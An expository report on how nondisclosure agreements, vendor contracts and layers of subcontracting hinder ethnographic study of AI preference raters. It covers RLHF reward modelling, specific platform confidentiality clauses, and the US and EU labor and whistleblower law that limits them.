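# Studying AI rating work behind nondisclosure agreements and vendor secrecy

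## What preference raters do and what a fieldworker would need to see

Preference raters are paid to compare or score an AI model's answers, and companies use their judgments to train or test the model. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They buy much of this work from vendors, which supply raters through an office workforce or an online platform. Raters are also called annotators, labelers, data workers, taskers and AI trainers. Labs use their choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that raters would prefer. RLHF became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

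A good part of preference rating is moral judgment. Raters decide whether an answer is harmful or disrespectful, following written instructions that cannot settle every case. Ethnographers, who study people by spending long periods among them, want to know how raters make those decisions in practice. They rarely get to watch the work done for frontier labs, because raters sign nondisclosure agreements and vendors keep their clients' projects closed to outsiders.

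### One rating from start to finish

The task begins with a prompt, the request that a user might type to a chatbot. The model produces two answers, which the rater sees together. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an early screen from Anthropic's work on its chatbot Claude. The rater talked with the model, chose between two possible replies, and could add notes or rate the conversation overall.

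Raters follow rating guidelines, which are written instructions for judging answers. The lab and vendor agree on these before the work starts, and Lambert describes them as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Raters often record their choice between two answers on a scale. Anthropic's early version had eight points, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. On some projects, raters also write a sentence or two explaining their choice.

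A reviewer may then compare the rater's choice and written reason with the guidelines and send the task back. Labs also use statistical checks. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) singles out comparison with "gold" labels that the system's designers supply and inter-rater agreement, which measures how often raters give the same judgment on the same item. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, describes a common arrangement in which raters get a PDF of instructions, start production work immediately, and face quality checks only after data collection ends. It recommends that raters first pass a test on a gold set and have a way to flag ambiguities early.

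The ratings that survive go into a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives every answer a score, r, and derives from two scores the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 0.5 and answer B at 1.5. The scores differ by 1, so the model's probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 27%, and its probability for B is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. That is about 0.31 if the rater picked B and 1.31 if the rater picked A. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both scores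 would not change them.

If four raters compare the same two answers to a moral question and three choose B, the gap in scores that best fits their votes is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The reward model therefore represents their moral disagreement the same way as a moderate difference in quality. If the lab takes a majority vote first, the split is lost. The strength of a preference can also be lost. Lambert notes that Anthropic's researchers reduced their eight-point scale to a binary signal before training. Finally, the lab trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

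### Where moral interpretation enters

In an invented case, a woman writes that her father, who is 81 and clear-headed, has stopped taking his heart tablets. She asks how to mix them into his food without his noticing. Answer A explains how to crush the tablets and which foods mask the taste, and suggests calling the pharmacist. Answer B declines to help her hide them, explains that her father has the right to refuse treatment, and suggests ways to involve his doctor. Under the guidelines, the rater should choose the answer that is more helpful, respectful and free of harm.

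Raters do moral interpretation when they turn a word such as "harmful" or "respectful" into a decision on a particular answer. Here, the harm could be the untreated heart condition or the deception. Respect could be owed to the daughter, who is frightened and asked a direct question, or to the father, who is not in the conversation.

Suppose three raters all choose B. One believes that deceiving a competent adult wrongs him. Another doesn't object to the deception but knows that some tablets are dangerous when crushed. The third would have picked A, but a reviewer marked down a similar choice last week. The dataset records the same label three times, so a reward model trained on it can't distinguish a moral principle from a concern about drug safety or a wish to avoid trouble. Written reasons help only somewhat, because the third rater has a strong incentive to write whatever the reviewer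 will accept.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace this difficulty to an assumption that RLHF inherited from older fields, that people have preferences and researchers can quantify all of them. They cite behavioral economists who doubt this assumption and think a stated preference may reflect perceived norms, duties or legal constraints. The third rater's choice fits that description well. Outsiders also can't easily work backward from the finished product, because labs have historically not released their reward models. Lambert still lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

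### What fieldwork adds to asking people

In fieldwork, a researcher spends an extended period among the people being studied, watching their work and sometimes doing it. An interviewer could learn a good deal by asking the three raters for their reasons, particularly from the third if she trusted the interviewer. But interviews depend on what people notice and remember about their own work, and someone who has made thousands of comparisons has habits she no longer notices.

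Survey research gives some idea of what can influence raters without their noticing. Eckman and colleagues report that raters' judgments shift toward or away from the item they have just seen, and that quality falls as a session goes on. In one experiment they describe, the share of items labeled as offensive language ranged from 52% to 59% across five designs of the same labeling task, and the share labeled as hate speech from 27% to 34%. A rater explaining her view of hate speech to an interviewer would be unlikely to mention the screen layout.

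A fieldworker would also need to see the conversations around the task. Coyne recounts that OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room while building InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and that Anthropic's researchers kept a Slack channel for hard cases. A ruling on hidden medication could come out of such an exchange and govern hundreds of later choices without ever reaching the written guidelines. A fieldworker who was present could follow the question, the ruling and how the raters interpreted it the next morning. She could also compare a rule with its use within the same hour, before anyone had revised their account of what happened.

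Raters may work more carefully when a fieldworker is watching, and what holds in one office may not hold in another. Even so, observing them in person is the most direct way to find out which of several possible reasons led a rater to choose a label.

### Four kinds of access

"Access" to rating work can mean four different things, and a researcher may have any one of them without the others.

The first kind of access is to the raters, the reviewers and the managers between them and the lab. They can explain how they reason, what they fear and how they learned the job. A researcher with only this kind of access hears about the hidden-tablets case as someone remembers it, probably with the details removed.

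A fieldworker would need to see the task as it appears on the rater's screen, including the prompt, both answers, the scale, any timer, and the order in which items arrive. Without that, nobody can tell whether a rater stretched a rule or applied it to an answer it plainly covered.

To understand raters' instructions, a fieldworker would need to see the rating guidelines, their revisions, worked examples and the rulings given in chat. A leaked copy of the guidelines may leave out everything raters learned afterward.

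Finally, a fieldworker would need to see how the lab filters and combines the ratings, and whether it uses them at all. Even the vendor's managers may lack this access. Lambert describes contracts in which data arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of ratings probably never contribute to a final model. A fieldworker could therefore spend a month watching raters reason carefully about moral questions and have no way to find out that their ratings had no effect on any chatbot.

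### What a rating is for

How much each kind of access matters depends on what the lab wants from its raters. Coyne separates three accounts of this, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and argues that RLHF researchers mix them in published work without saying so.

On the extension view, raters stand in for the lab's own staff and judge as the staff would if they had more time. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out many applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The father's right to refuse his tablets then matters only if the lab thinks it does, and staff may overrule a rater whenever they disagree. A fieldworker studying this kind of rating needs to find out how raters learn to anticipate the client. She needs to see the instructions, the corrections and the chat room more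 than she needs to know the raters' personal convictions.

On the evidence account, a rating gives the lab information it does not already have, such as whether crushing a given tablet is dangerous or what a community finds offensive. The lab should look for expertise on questions of fact, and for a representative pool or people who read their community well on questions of community standards. Anthropic's researchers came close to this account in 2022 when they let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne points out that the Slack channel reduced the independence that made those judgments worth having. A fieldworker here has to find out what raters draw on, whose standards they have in mind, and how far reviewers have already shaped their answers.

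Authority is the most demanding of the three. Raters chosen to represent the public settle the question themselves, as a sort of "mini-legislature", and their decision binds the lab to some degree even if the lab thinks it is mistaken. A fieldworker could learn whether raters think they have this authority by visiting their workplace, but would need to see how they are recruited and how the lab uses their ratings to learn whether they actually have it.

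The accounts also conflict in practice. A lab that removes raters for disagreeing with its staff cannot also claim that the remaining raters speak for the public. If it does, it may appear to have passed responsibility for the model's behavior to others while still making the decisions itself. And when guidelines ask only for answers that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one rater may guess at company policy while another follows her conscience. Coyne suspects that this confusion partly explains why raters so rarely agree. His evidence comes from what researchers wrote about their methods, so he has not tested this against raters at work. He calls for interviews and studies of how raters experience annotation.

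### From comparing answers to writing criteria

Generalists who compare responses now do only part of the work, and recruiters also look for professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. These figures show demand for expertise, but advertised rates and a head count on one platform do not show how the labs divide their spending.

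The product of the work has also changed, from a choice between answers to a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging answers to one prompt, often with a weight on each item. For the hidden-tablets case, a doctor might write "explains that a competent adult may refuse treatment" and give it five points, then subtract two for any advice on masking the taste. The doctor would be doing the moral interpretation once, in advance, for every answer the model might produce. A rubric is easier to study than a choice because its criteria are written down. But a person or an automated grader must still decide whether each answer meets them, and the rubric doesn't record why the doctor chose five points rather than three.

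It is harder to establish how often professionals write these lists themselves. In the published recipes that Lambert reproduces, language models both draft and apply the rubric. One recipe prompts the drafting model for 7 to 20 weighted items per science question.

AI feedback goes further by replacing the human comparison with a model's. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a model picks whichever of two answers fits a principle better. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a model's costs less than a cent. He also considers human ratings noisier but less prone to systematic bias, and cites research in which the best results came from sending difficult items to people and the rest to a model. Where labs divide the work this way, human raters see fewer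 cases, and a larger share of them resemble the one about the tablets. Whoever writes the principles makes the other moral decisions, usually inside the lab, where it is harder for a fieldworker to observe them.

### How much human rating remains

Human preference rating continued into the second half of 2026. The clearest statement of this is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, which says the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The card doesn't give the number of workers, hours or ratings.

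It is less clear whether Google's preference data comes from paid raters. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union last updated in July, lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of training the Gemini 3 Pro family. But chatbot companies can also collect preferences from ordinary users, and Google acknowledges in the same document that it trains on users' chats. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades developers on disclosure, gave Google zero for explaining how it acquires its data, although Google had named human preference data in its reply.

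OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not mention preference ratings. OpenAI reports that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and gives the example of experienced professionals producing samples of knowledge work. The omission does not show that the company has stopped buying comparisons, because the EU form has no separate field for them.

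None of these disclosures gives a quantity. Lambert writes in his textbook, current to September 2026, that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that frontier labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. That gives the labs a commercial reason to keep the work secret.

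## What nondisclosure agreements forbid and where the law limits them

Raters on online platforms usually accept a duty of secrecy by clicking a button when they register. Some vendors publish these terms, but raters may also sign agreements that are not public. HumanSignal, a US labeling-software company, warns its annotators in the help page *Confidentiality and NDA Obligations* that they may have to sign separate NDAs for particular projects. The short worker terms that the hiring startup Mercor publishes contain no confidentiality clause, so any such duty must be in another document. Fairwork (2025), a research project that grades platforms on working conditions, found clear and accessible terms at only seven of the online work platforms it assessed.

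Some of the pressure for NDAs comes from the companies that buy data work. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research organization SOMO, traced the suppliers of five large technology companies. The study is based on media reports, union statements and company publications, and despite its title, it does not compare contracts. Silva found that Amazon promotes labeling vendors on its cloud marketplace by telling customers it screens them for security and for whether their employees sign NDAs. She found no indication that Amazon screens them for working conditions.

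### What the clauses cover

Toloka, a Dutch-registered company whose platforms include Mindrift, defines confidential information as everything a rater gains access to through the work, unless it is already lawfully available to the public. Its terms, in force since January, specifically mention task guidelines and customers' identities (Toloka, 2026). The *Annotator Master Services Agreement* of Claru AI, a trade name of the US company Reka AI, treats annotation guidelines and quality metrics as trade secrets and forbids raters to use what they learn to advise anyone else on good labeling practice. At HumanSignal, confidential material includes the rater's own work, so in the invented case of the father's heart tablets, the reason a rater typed for choosing answer B would be as secret as the prompt.

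Toloka, Claru AI and Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, all forbid raters to name the client. Claru AI's raters also need its written approval to name the company or the subject matter of their contract in an interview. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid raters to share screenshots, print anything, discuss projects outside approved channels, or keep their own records or logs about the material. A rater who kept a diary of difficult cases for a researcher would break the rule on records even if she never shared the diary.

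Nondisclosure agreements seldom list working conditions as confidential, but some define confidential information in ways that cover pay. Toloka makes the terms of every task confidential, and those terms set the payment. Claru AI does the same with "project details", which elsewhere in the contract include compensation and deadlines. HumanSignal, by contrast, tells raters that they may share what they earn.

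The duty of confidentiality also continues after the work ends. Claru AI's raters are bound for five years after the agreement ends. Toloka's raters are bound for at least five years after they close their accounts, and their duty never expires for personal data.

A rater who breaks these rules is most likely to lose work. Outlier can remove her from tasks or disable her account. Claru AI can end the agreement at once and, if it does so for a material breach, owes her no further payment. It can also ask a court for an injunction ordering her to stop disclosing. Both Claru AI and Toloka require raters to indemnify them, meaning raters must cover the company's losses and legal costs if a breach leads someone else, such as a client, to sue. Claru AI caps its own liability to a rater at the fees for the project in dispute, but sets no such cap on the rater's liability. Toloka's published terms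 leave the limits on liability unclear, because the section headed "Limitation of Liability" repeats the confidentiality clause word for word, apparently by mistake.

### Why a rater cannot simply agree to be watched

A rater can let a researcher record her voice, her face and her reasons, but she can't consent for others whose material is on her screen. Under Toloka's terms, the customer owns the data and instructions it supplies, Toloka owns its labeling guides and rubrics, and the rater has only the limited rights she needs to do the task. If a prompt came from a real user, that user also has an interest in it. Toloka counts granting access to confidential information as disclosure, so a rater would breach her contract by letting someone read her screen, even if neither of them takes notes.

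Even with the vendor's permission, a researcher may also need the client's. HumanSignal's confidentiality clause benefits any third party that entrusted material to the company, so a client could object to an arrangement that HumanSignal had accepted. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* pass such duties on to subcontractors, who may use confidential data only to provide the agreed services, and only as the contract, the customer and OpenAI permit. These measures concern professional services and may not apply to rating vendors, but under a similar rule, a vendor's manager would need the client's approval to let an ethnographer watch a shift.

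Secretly watching a rater work also puts the rater at risk, because her work may be monitored. Claru AI may record her screen, keystrokes and working rhythm, and Toloka's virtual work environments can capture screenshots and clipboard changes. A researcher could stay within the rules by facing away from the screen, but then she couldn't connect what the rater does to any particular answer. She could also bring invented cases for the rater to judge, which would show her the rater's reasoning, but without the client's guidelines or the reviewer who enforces them.

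### What a researcher gives up by signing

A researcher who registers as a rater can see the screen raters work on, but she accepts the same contract as they do. Toloka permits use of its platforms only for the purposes in its terms, which do not include research. Claru AI forbids its raters to publish or share information about its annotation methods unless it approves in writing, which would in effect give it a veto over her article. Even if it rarely refused, readers could not know whether she had left out unflattering findings to get approval.

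An ethnographer who works as a rater could also lose control of her notes. Claru AI's contract requires raters to assign to the company any writings, ideas and discoveries they create in connection with the work, along with notes that accompany their annotations. A court might well decide that this doesn't cover her field diary, but she would have to argue the point. For a year after her last project, Claru AI can also demand business records to check that she has kept its secrets. If her notes counted as business records, she could not promise anonymity to the coworkers who appear in them. HumanSignal requires raters to delete any copies of confidential material they still have when they leave, which would make it difficult for another scholar to check her evidence later.

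Signing can also restrict how she uses other sources. Claru AI exempts information that is public through no act of the rater, so she could still discuss guidelines that a newspaper had printed. It exempts material from third parties only if they had the right to pass it on. A colleague who had never signed would owe Claru AI no contractual duty over a privately leaked copy, although trade secrets law might apply to him.

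### What workers believe they have signed

Many workers seem to keep quiet about more than their contracts require. In *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025) argue that NDAs work largely through fear. They compare the effect to surveillance, where people police themselves because they know someone might be watching. A worker who can't tell which remarks would breach her NDA, and who could lose her income over one, has good reason to say nothing.

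In research for the labor rights organization Equidem, most of the data labelers and content moderators approached in Colombia and Kenya refused interviews. Organizers and union leaders told Equidem that they refused because of NDAs. A former labeler on a Meta contract in Colombia said people there would not even say the word "NDA". Onyango, a young Kenyan labeler, said he could share nothing with his family because he had signed one.

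This supports the argument but doesn't show how much of the silence is due to NDAs. The people who refused did not give their reasons themselves, and some may have distrusted a stranger or had no time. The organizers see many frightened workers, but they also campaign against these agreements. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee quote no contract clauses, so readers cannot compare what the workers feared with what they had signed.

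These workers' caution can be roughly compared with the published terms, though not with their own contracts. Onyango's caution about his tasks would be correct under Toloka's or Claru AI's terms, which make no exception for relatives or therapists, though Claru AI does let raters consult a lawyer in confidence. But a rater's exhaustion is not information she obtained through a platform, and she could tell her family that the day's work had upset her without describing the tasks. Nothing in these documents, which the companies have published online, requires workers to avoid saying "NDA".

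An NDA that stops workers from naming a company can also shield it from their complaints. Rojas, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan labeler in Medellín who said one employer had failed to pay her about $900. She could not name the company because of an NDA. A clause like Claru AI's would stop her from naming it in an interview. Readers therefore cannot check her accusation, and the company need not answer it.

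Other workers in the same article spoke under their own names. One was a vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, and another was a union member whom the vendor GlobalLogic had already dismissed. Workers who have an organization's support or have already lost their jobs may find it easier to talk, which would bias any sample of workers who agree to speak. To tell whether the contract itself or fear keeps workers silent, an interviewer would need to read what each worker signed and then ask her what she thinks it forbids.

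### US labor law on pay and conditions

US law protects employees, unionized or not, who discuss their pay and working conditions or act together to improve them. An employer cannot lawfully use an NDA to take away this right. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces it, and GlobalLogic raters have brought the issue before the board.

The Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint in February 2025 against GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that, according to the union, managed around 1,800 employees rating and training Google's AI products. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that Ricardo Levario, who led a team of "super-raters", had circulated a union survey about pay and benefits. He said management deleted posts about working conditions, introduced a policy for internal "social spaces", and fired him for violating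 it. The union alleged that the policy banned talk of wages but allowed other non-work subjects. In a recording the union shared, a manager encouraged employees to post memes and said money and days off were subjects for one-on-one conversations. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment. Google said Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions.

Ten months later, in December 2025, the NLRB's official docket, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), still listed the case as open. Two more charges followed. One, in a second NLRB docket of the same name, concerns a discharge. The other, in the NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025), alleges coercive rules and retaliation. Both were open in April 2026. The dockets record accusations, and the board has not found that GlobalLogic broke the law. If it does, it can order the company to change the policy and reinstate workers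 with back pay, but it cannot impose punitive damages.

The board has become less favorable to workers. It lost its quorum after President Trump dismissed appointees in January 2025 and later regained it with a Republican majority. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*, from December 2026, describes an August memorandum from the general counsel listing Biden-era precedents to challenge. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the majority's first reversal of precedent made it easier for employers to discipline employees for outbursts during protected activity.

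A decision about Tesla is more relevant to GlobalLogic. According to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*, the board upheld a company rule restricting the use of its technology at a plant where employees were organizing. GlobalLogic could argue that it too was only controlling its own channels. The union would presumably answer that allowing jokes in a channel but banning discussion of wages singles out protected speech. None of these developments removes the underlying right, which Congress wrote into the statute.

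A more basic limit is that the statute covers employees but not independent contractors. Toloka, Claru AI, Outlier and HumanSignal all classify their raters as contractors. That label doesn't settle a rater's legal status, because the NLRB looks at the actual working relationship, but a rater who wanted protection would first have to win the argument that they are an employee. Related disputes over wages are under way. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a proposed class action in California on behalf of annotators working on projects for Meta and OpenAI. Morse's *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (2026) reports that Mercor asked a judge in Texas to send a similar case to arbitration. A win for the workers in either suit would help raters argue that they are employees, but it would not bind the NLRB.

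Even employees get limited help from this law if they want to talk to an ethnographer. They can compare wages and, in many circumstances, take their complaints to the press, but they gain no right to show anyone a client's prompts. An academic interview about how a rater understands the word "respectful" may not count as protected activity if it has no connection to improving her working conditions.

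### Harassment, whistleblowing and trade secrets

Other laws protect particular disclosures, and several of them cover contractors. The US Speak Out Act of 2022 prevents courts from enforcing an NDA against someone alleging unlawful sexual harassment or assault if they signed it before the dispute arose. The act's findings mention agreements with independent contractors, so platform raters can probably rely on it. It does not protect a rater who wants to discuss wages, guidelines or moral judgment.

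HumanSignal's terms describe a broader US protection under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A person is immune from trade secrets claims if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include it in a court filing under seal. The immunity also covers contractors, and companies are supposed to give notice of it in their confidentiality agreements. Claru AI's confidentiality section omits this notice. Its raters still have the immunity, but they would not know it from the contract alone. Toloka's only stated exception is for disclosures that public agencies request and the law requires, which would not reassure a rater thinking of approaching a regulator on her own initiative.

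The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they discover through work. It also covers the self-employed and people who work for subcontractors, and an NDA cannot waive its protections. The AI Act gives the same protection to people who report infringements of the Act. But much of what an ethnographer wants to learn involves no breach, such as how a rater weighed a father's autonomy against his daughter's fear.

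The exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 are wider. A trade secrets claim fails if someone disclosed the information in exercising freedom of expression, or revealed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. It also fails if workers disclosed the information to their representatives, who needed it to do their job. The directive has no separate exception for academic research, so a researcher would have to rely on freedom of expression, and it is uncertain how a court would weigh that. A company might still sue a rater for breach of contract, and the result would depend on national law.

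### The EU Platform Work Directive

EU member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. According to *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, the directive gives platform workers rights to their data and to explanations of automated decisions, and bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional states and personal beliefs. The directive also requires countries to presume employment where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the worker, although the platform can rebut this presumption.

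The directive's general definition includes work done online, so a rater in Spain can qualify if the platform uses automated monitoring or decision-making. The directive doesn't mention click workers specifically, according to Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the European Parliament who helped pass it and spoke to Rojas. Its data rights also extend to genuine contractors. The directive doesn't cover a rater in Nairobi, because it applies only to work done inside the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters.

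The directive's most relevant provision for the study of secrecy requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives. Outlier's ban on discussing projects outside approved channels would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. However, the directive gives workers no general right to publish a client's material, and those in a country that missed the deadline may be unable to use its provisions directly against a private platform.

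*Data Laws at Work* is skeptical of how much such rights achieve. Ride-hailing drivers went to European courts and won access to information from Uber and Ola about pay and dismissals, but they could not turn those victories into systematic improvements. The essay recommends restricting harmful practices directly. The information itself might still be useful to a researcher, whose needs are more modest.

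### How far the companies' reasons reach

Companies have good reason to keep parts of this work secret, because rivals could use customer plans and guidelines to copy an expensive training program. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports Scale AI's allegation that a former manager downloaded more than 100 customer strategy documents and other files while communicating with Mercor. According to Silva, Google cut ties with Scale AI after Meta agreed to buy 49% of it, reportedly because Google wanted to keep Meta from seeing its strategy and data. These cases support rules against copying files and revealing unreleased projects. They give much less support to Claru AI's ban on general advice about labeling, which covers skills that a rater would take to any later job.

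User privacy is a stronger reason for secrecy, and it justifies Toloka's indefinite duty to keep personal data confidential. It does not justify stopping a rater from describing her own reasoning if she removes every detail about the user. Clients also have reason to worry about security. SC World reports that a breach at Mercor exposed sensitive personal information and led Meta to pause its work with the company. But the breach came through an interface that thousands of companies reportedly used, so stricter NDAs for raters would not have prevented it.

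Secrecy also keeps tests valid. If someone posts an evaluation prompt and its preferred answer online, a later model may be trained on them, and a good score will then be weak evidence of its ability. HumanSignal's ban on entering task material into outside AI systems follows directly from this concern. A test needs to stay secret for as long as the company uses it, which may be much longer or shorter than five years.

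A related worry is that people will manipulate the ratings. Raters who share answers make their agreement look like independent evidence, and raters who recognize the gold items can be careful only on those. A rater who knows which lab built each model might favor one of them. These are good reasons to restrict discussion of live tasks and to hide the client's name from raters while they work. They no longer apply once the project is over and the lab has used or discarded the results.

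None of these reasons justifies a general ban on discussing pay, hours or how managers treat people. US law doesn't let employers silence employees about pay on the ground that rates reveal margins and help competitors recruit, though vendors might make that argument. HumanSignal protects its clients' material while letting contractors disclose their earnings. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee likewise propose that NDAs cover proprietary data but not working conditions.

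Rating guidelines are a harder case. The companies have a strong commercial case for keeping them secret, and the detailed examples may also serve as test items. Yet an ethnographer studying moral interpretation needs them. A lab could publish its general rules about deception or respect and withhold the examples it uses for testing, but Toloka's and Claru AI's terms make both equally confidential.

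## How subcontracting and remote platforms hide the work

A researcher has to find out which companies are involved before she can ask a lab to publish its rules or let her watch raters apply them. Silva counted at least 30 vendors supplying data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone appears to use 18, and the list is probably incomplete. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. Vendors with an office workforce are called business process outsourcing firms (BPOs).

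### Google, GlobalLogic and the staffing firms

Raters who work on Google's Gemini chatbot at least know whose product they are judging. Google bought the work from GlobalLogic, the Hitachi subsidiary in the labor board cases. GlobalLogic employed some raters directly and brought in others through smaller staffing firms. Workers told Wired in September 2025 that direct employees earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those from staffing firms earned $18 to $22 for the same job. The American union CWA says "complex webs of contractors" employ US data workers in general.

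A rater hired through a staffing firm deals with three companies. The staffing firm pays her, GlobalLogic runs the project, and Google presumably approves the rules she applies. The staffing firm could introduce her to a researcher but couldn't let the researcher into GlobalLogic's meetings. GlobalLogic could, but it would probably need Google's consent to show anyone the prompts and guidelines. Because of the pay gap, a researcher who recruited only GlobalLogic's direct employees would also miss the raters with the least money to fall back on if they argued with a reviewer.

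### Surge AI and DataAnnotation.tech

Raters for Surge AI may not know the name of the vendor, let alone the lab. For *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed nine people who had been doing surveys or small tasks on other sites when Taskup.ai, DataAnnotation.tech or a similarly generic website recruited them. These sites all appeared to belong to Surge, whose customers included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, would neither confirm nor deny the connection. He said the secrecy came from clients' demands for confidentiality.

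The link between DataAnnotation and Surge AI is less obscure now. The Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) describes DataAnnotation, without qualification, as Surge AI's platform. But in *Data that Speaks for Itself, Independence that Speaks Volumes*, a June 2025 statement to clients, Surge AI says that it rarely discusses its work publicly and that this is "by design".

Surge classifies its raters as independent contractors, which the proposed class action in California disputes. A researcher therefore has no acknowledged employer to approach. Raters may also have no detailed rules to show. One woman told Dzieza that she talked with a chatbot and rated its replies by whatever criteria she liked, often asking it things that had come up with her seven-year-old daughter. She hadn't worked out what the company wanted from this. An interviewer could learn a lot from her about how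 she judges an answer, but not whether the lab wanted her personal taste or was using her to represent a larger public.

### Scale AI, Remotasks and Outlier

Scale AI has dealt with raters under two names, Remotasks and Outlier. A Kenyan whom Dzieza calls Joe trained hundreds of people for Remotasks in Nairobi and learned only from Dzieza that it belonged to Scale. At the time, the Scale and Remotasks websites did not mention each other, and Scale said it used a separate name because its clients needed confidentiality. Outlier does not reveal its clients, but *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the Berlin-based nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, cites documents indicating that they include Google and Meta. Meta also owns part of Scale.

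Raters sometimes identify the client by accident. A woman in Texas, whom Dzieza calls Anna, joined a Slack room of 1,500 people working on a project called Dolphin. She later discovered that Dolphin was Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot. When she asked it what its purpose was, its reply included a link to DeepMind's website. In another case, Dzieza saw that the instructions for a Kenyan rater's task nearly matched OpenAI's, and inferred that the man had probably been training ChatGPT.

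On the Sparrow project, Anna and DeepMind's researchers both interpreted the rules. Anna compared answers for accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, and wrote out her reasons. The researchers met weekly to rerate data themselves and discuss ambiguous cases, and consulted ethics specialists on the hardest ones. Four of the researchers once debated whether Sparrow had assumed the gender of a user who wanted relationship advice. A fieldworker beside Anna would have seen how she applied "harmless" but not the researchers' discussions of what it should mean. Scale could have let a fieldworker watch Anna work, with DeepMind's consent, but only DeepMind could have given her access to those discussions.

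### Who could give permission

Suppose a researcher wants to watch raters compare the two answers about the father's heart tablets. An Outlier rater is willing, but the client would have to agree too. The rater doesn't know who the client is, and Outlier won't tell the researcher. If the researcher guesses the client correctly and writes to that lab, the lab can reply that the raters work for someone else.

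According to Silva, Google and Meta have both taken that position in court when data workers sought to hold them responsible as employers. Techweez's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged* (2026) describes an ongoing case in Kenya that tests whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for moderators it never formally employed. Both companies were responding to legal claims, but a lab that takes the same position also has a reason to refuse an ethnographer, because arranging her visit and setting its terms would be evidence that it controls the workplace.

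Vendors have their own reasons to be cautious about researchers. Silva found that a single technology client can account for between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, recounts that Daniel Motaung led an attempt in 2019 to unionize Facebook moderators at Sama, a data-labeling firm with offices in Kenya and Uganda. His dismissal letter said he had put Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Whatever the reason for the firing, the letter shows that managers were concerned about the client's reaction, and a manager with that concern would hesitate to let a researcher in.

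Sama did nevertheless admit researchers. The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar ran a randomized trial with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for its training course. Those who got the training and a referral to Sama's delivery center earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, while those who got the training alone gained nothing. Sama also invited the Fairwork project to assess its East African operations in 2023. Fairwork (2025) reports that the company initially received no points and later supplied more evidence. So a vendor can permit research that may embarrass it. However, both projects concerned matters that Sama could largely disclose on its own, such as earnings and working conditions. Neither required a client to reveal how Sama's workers should judge the client's material.

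### Fieldwork without a workplace

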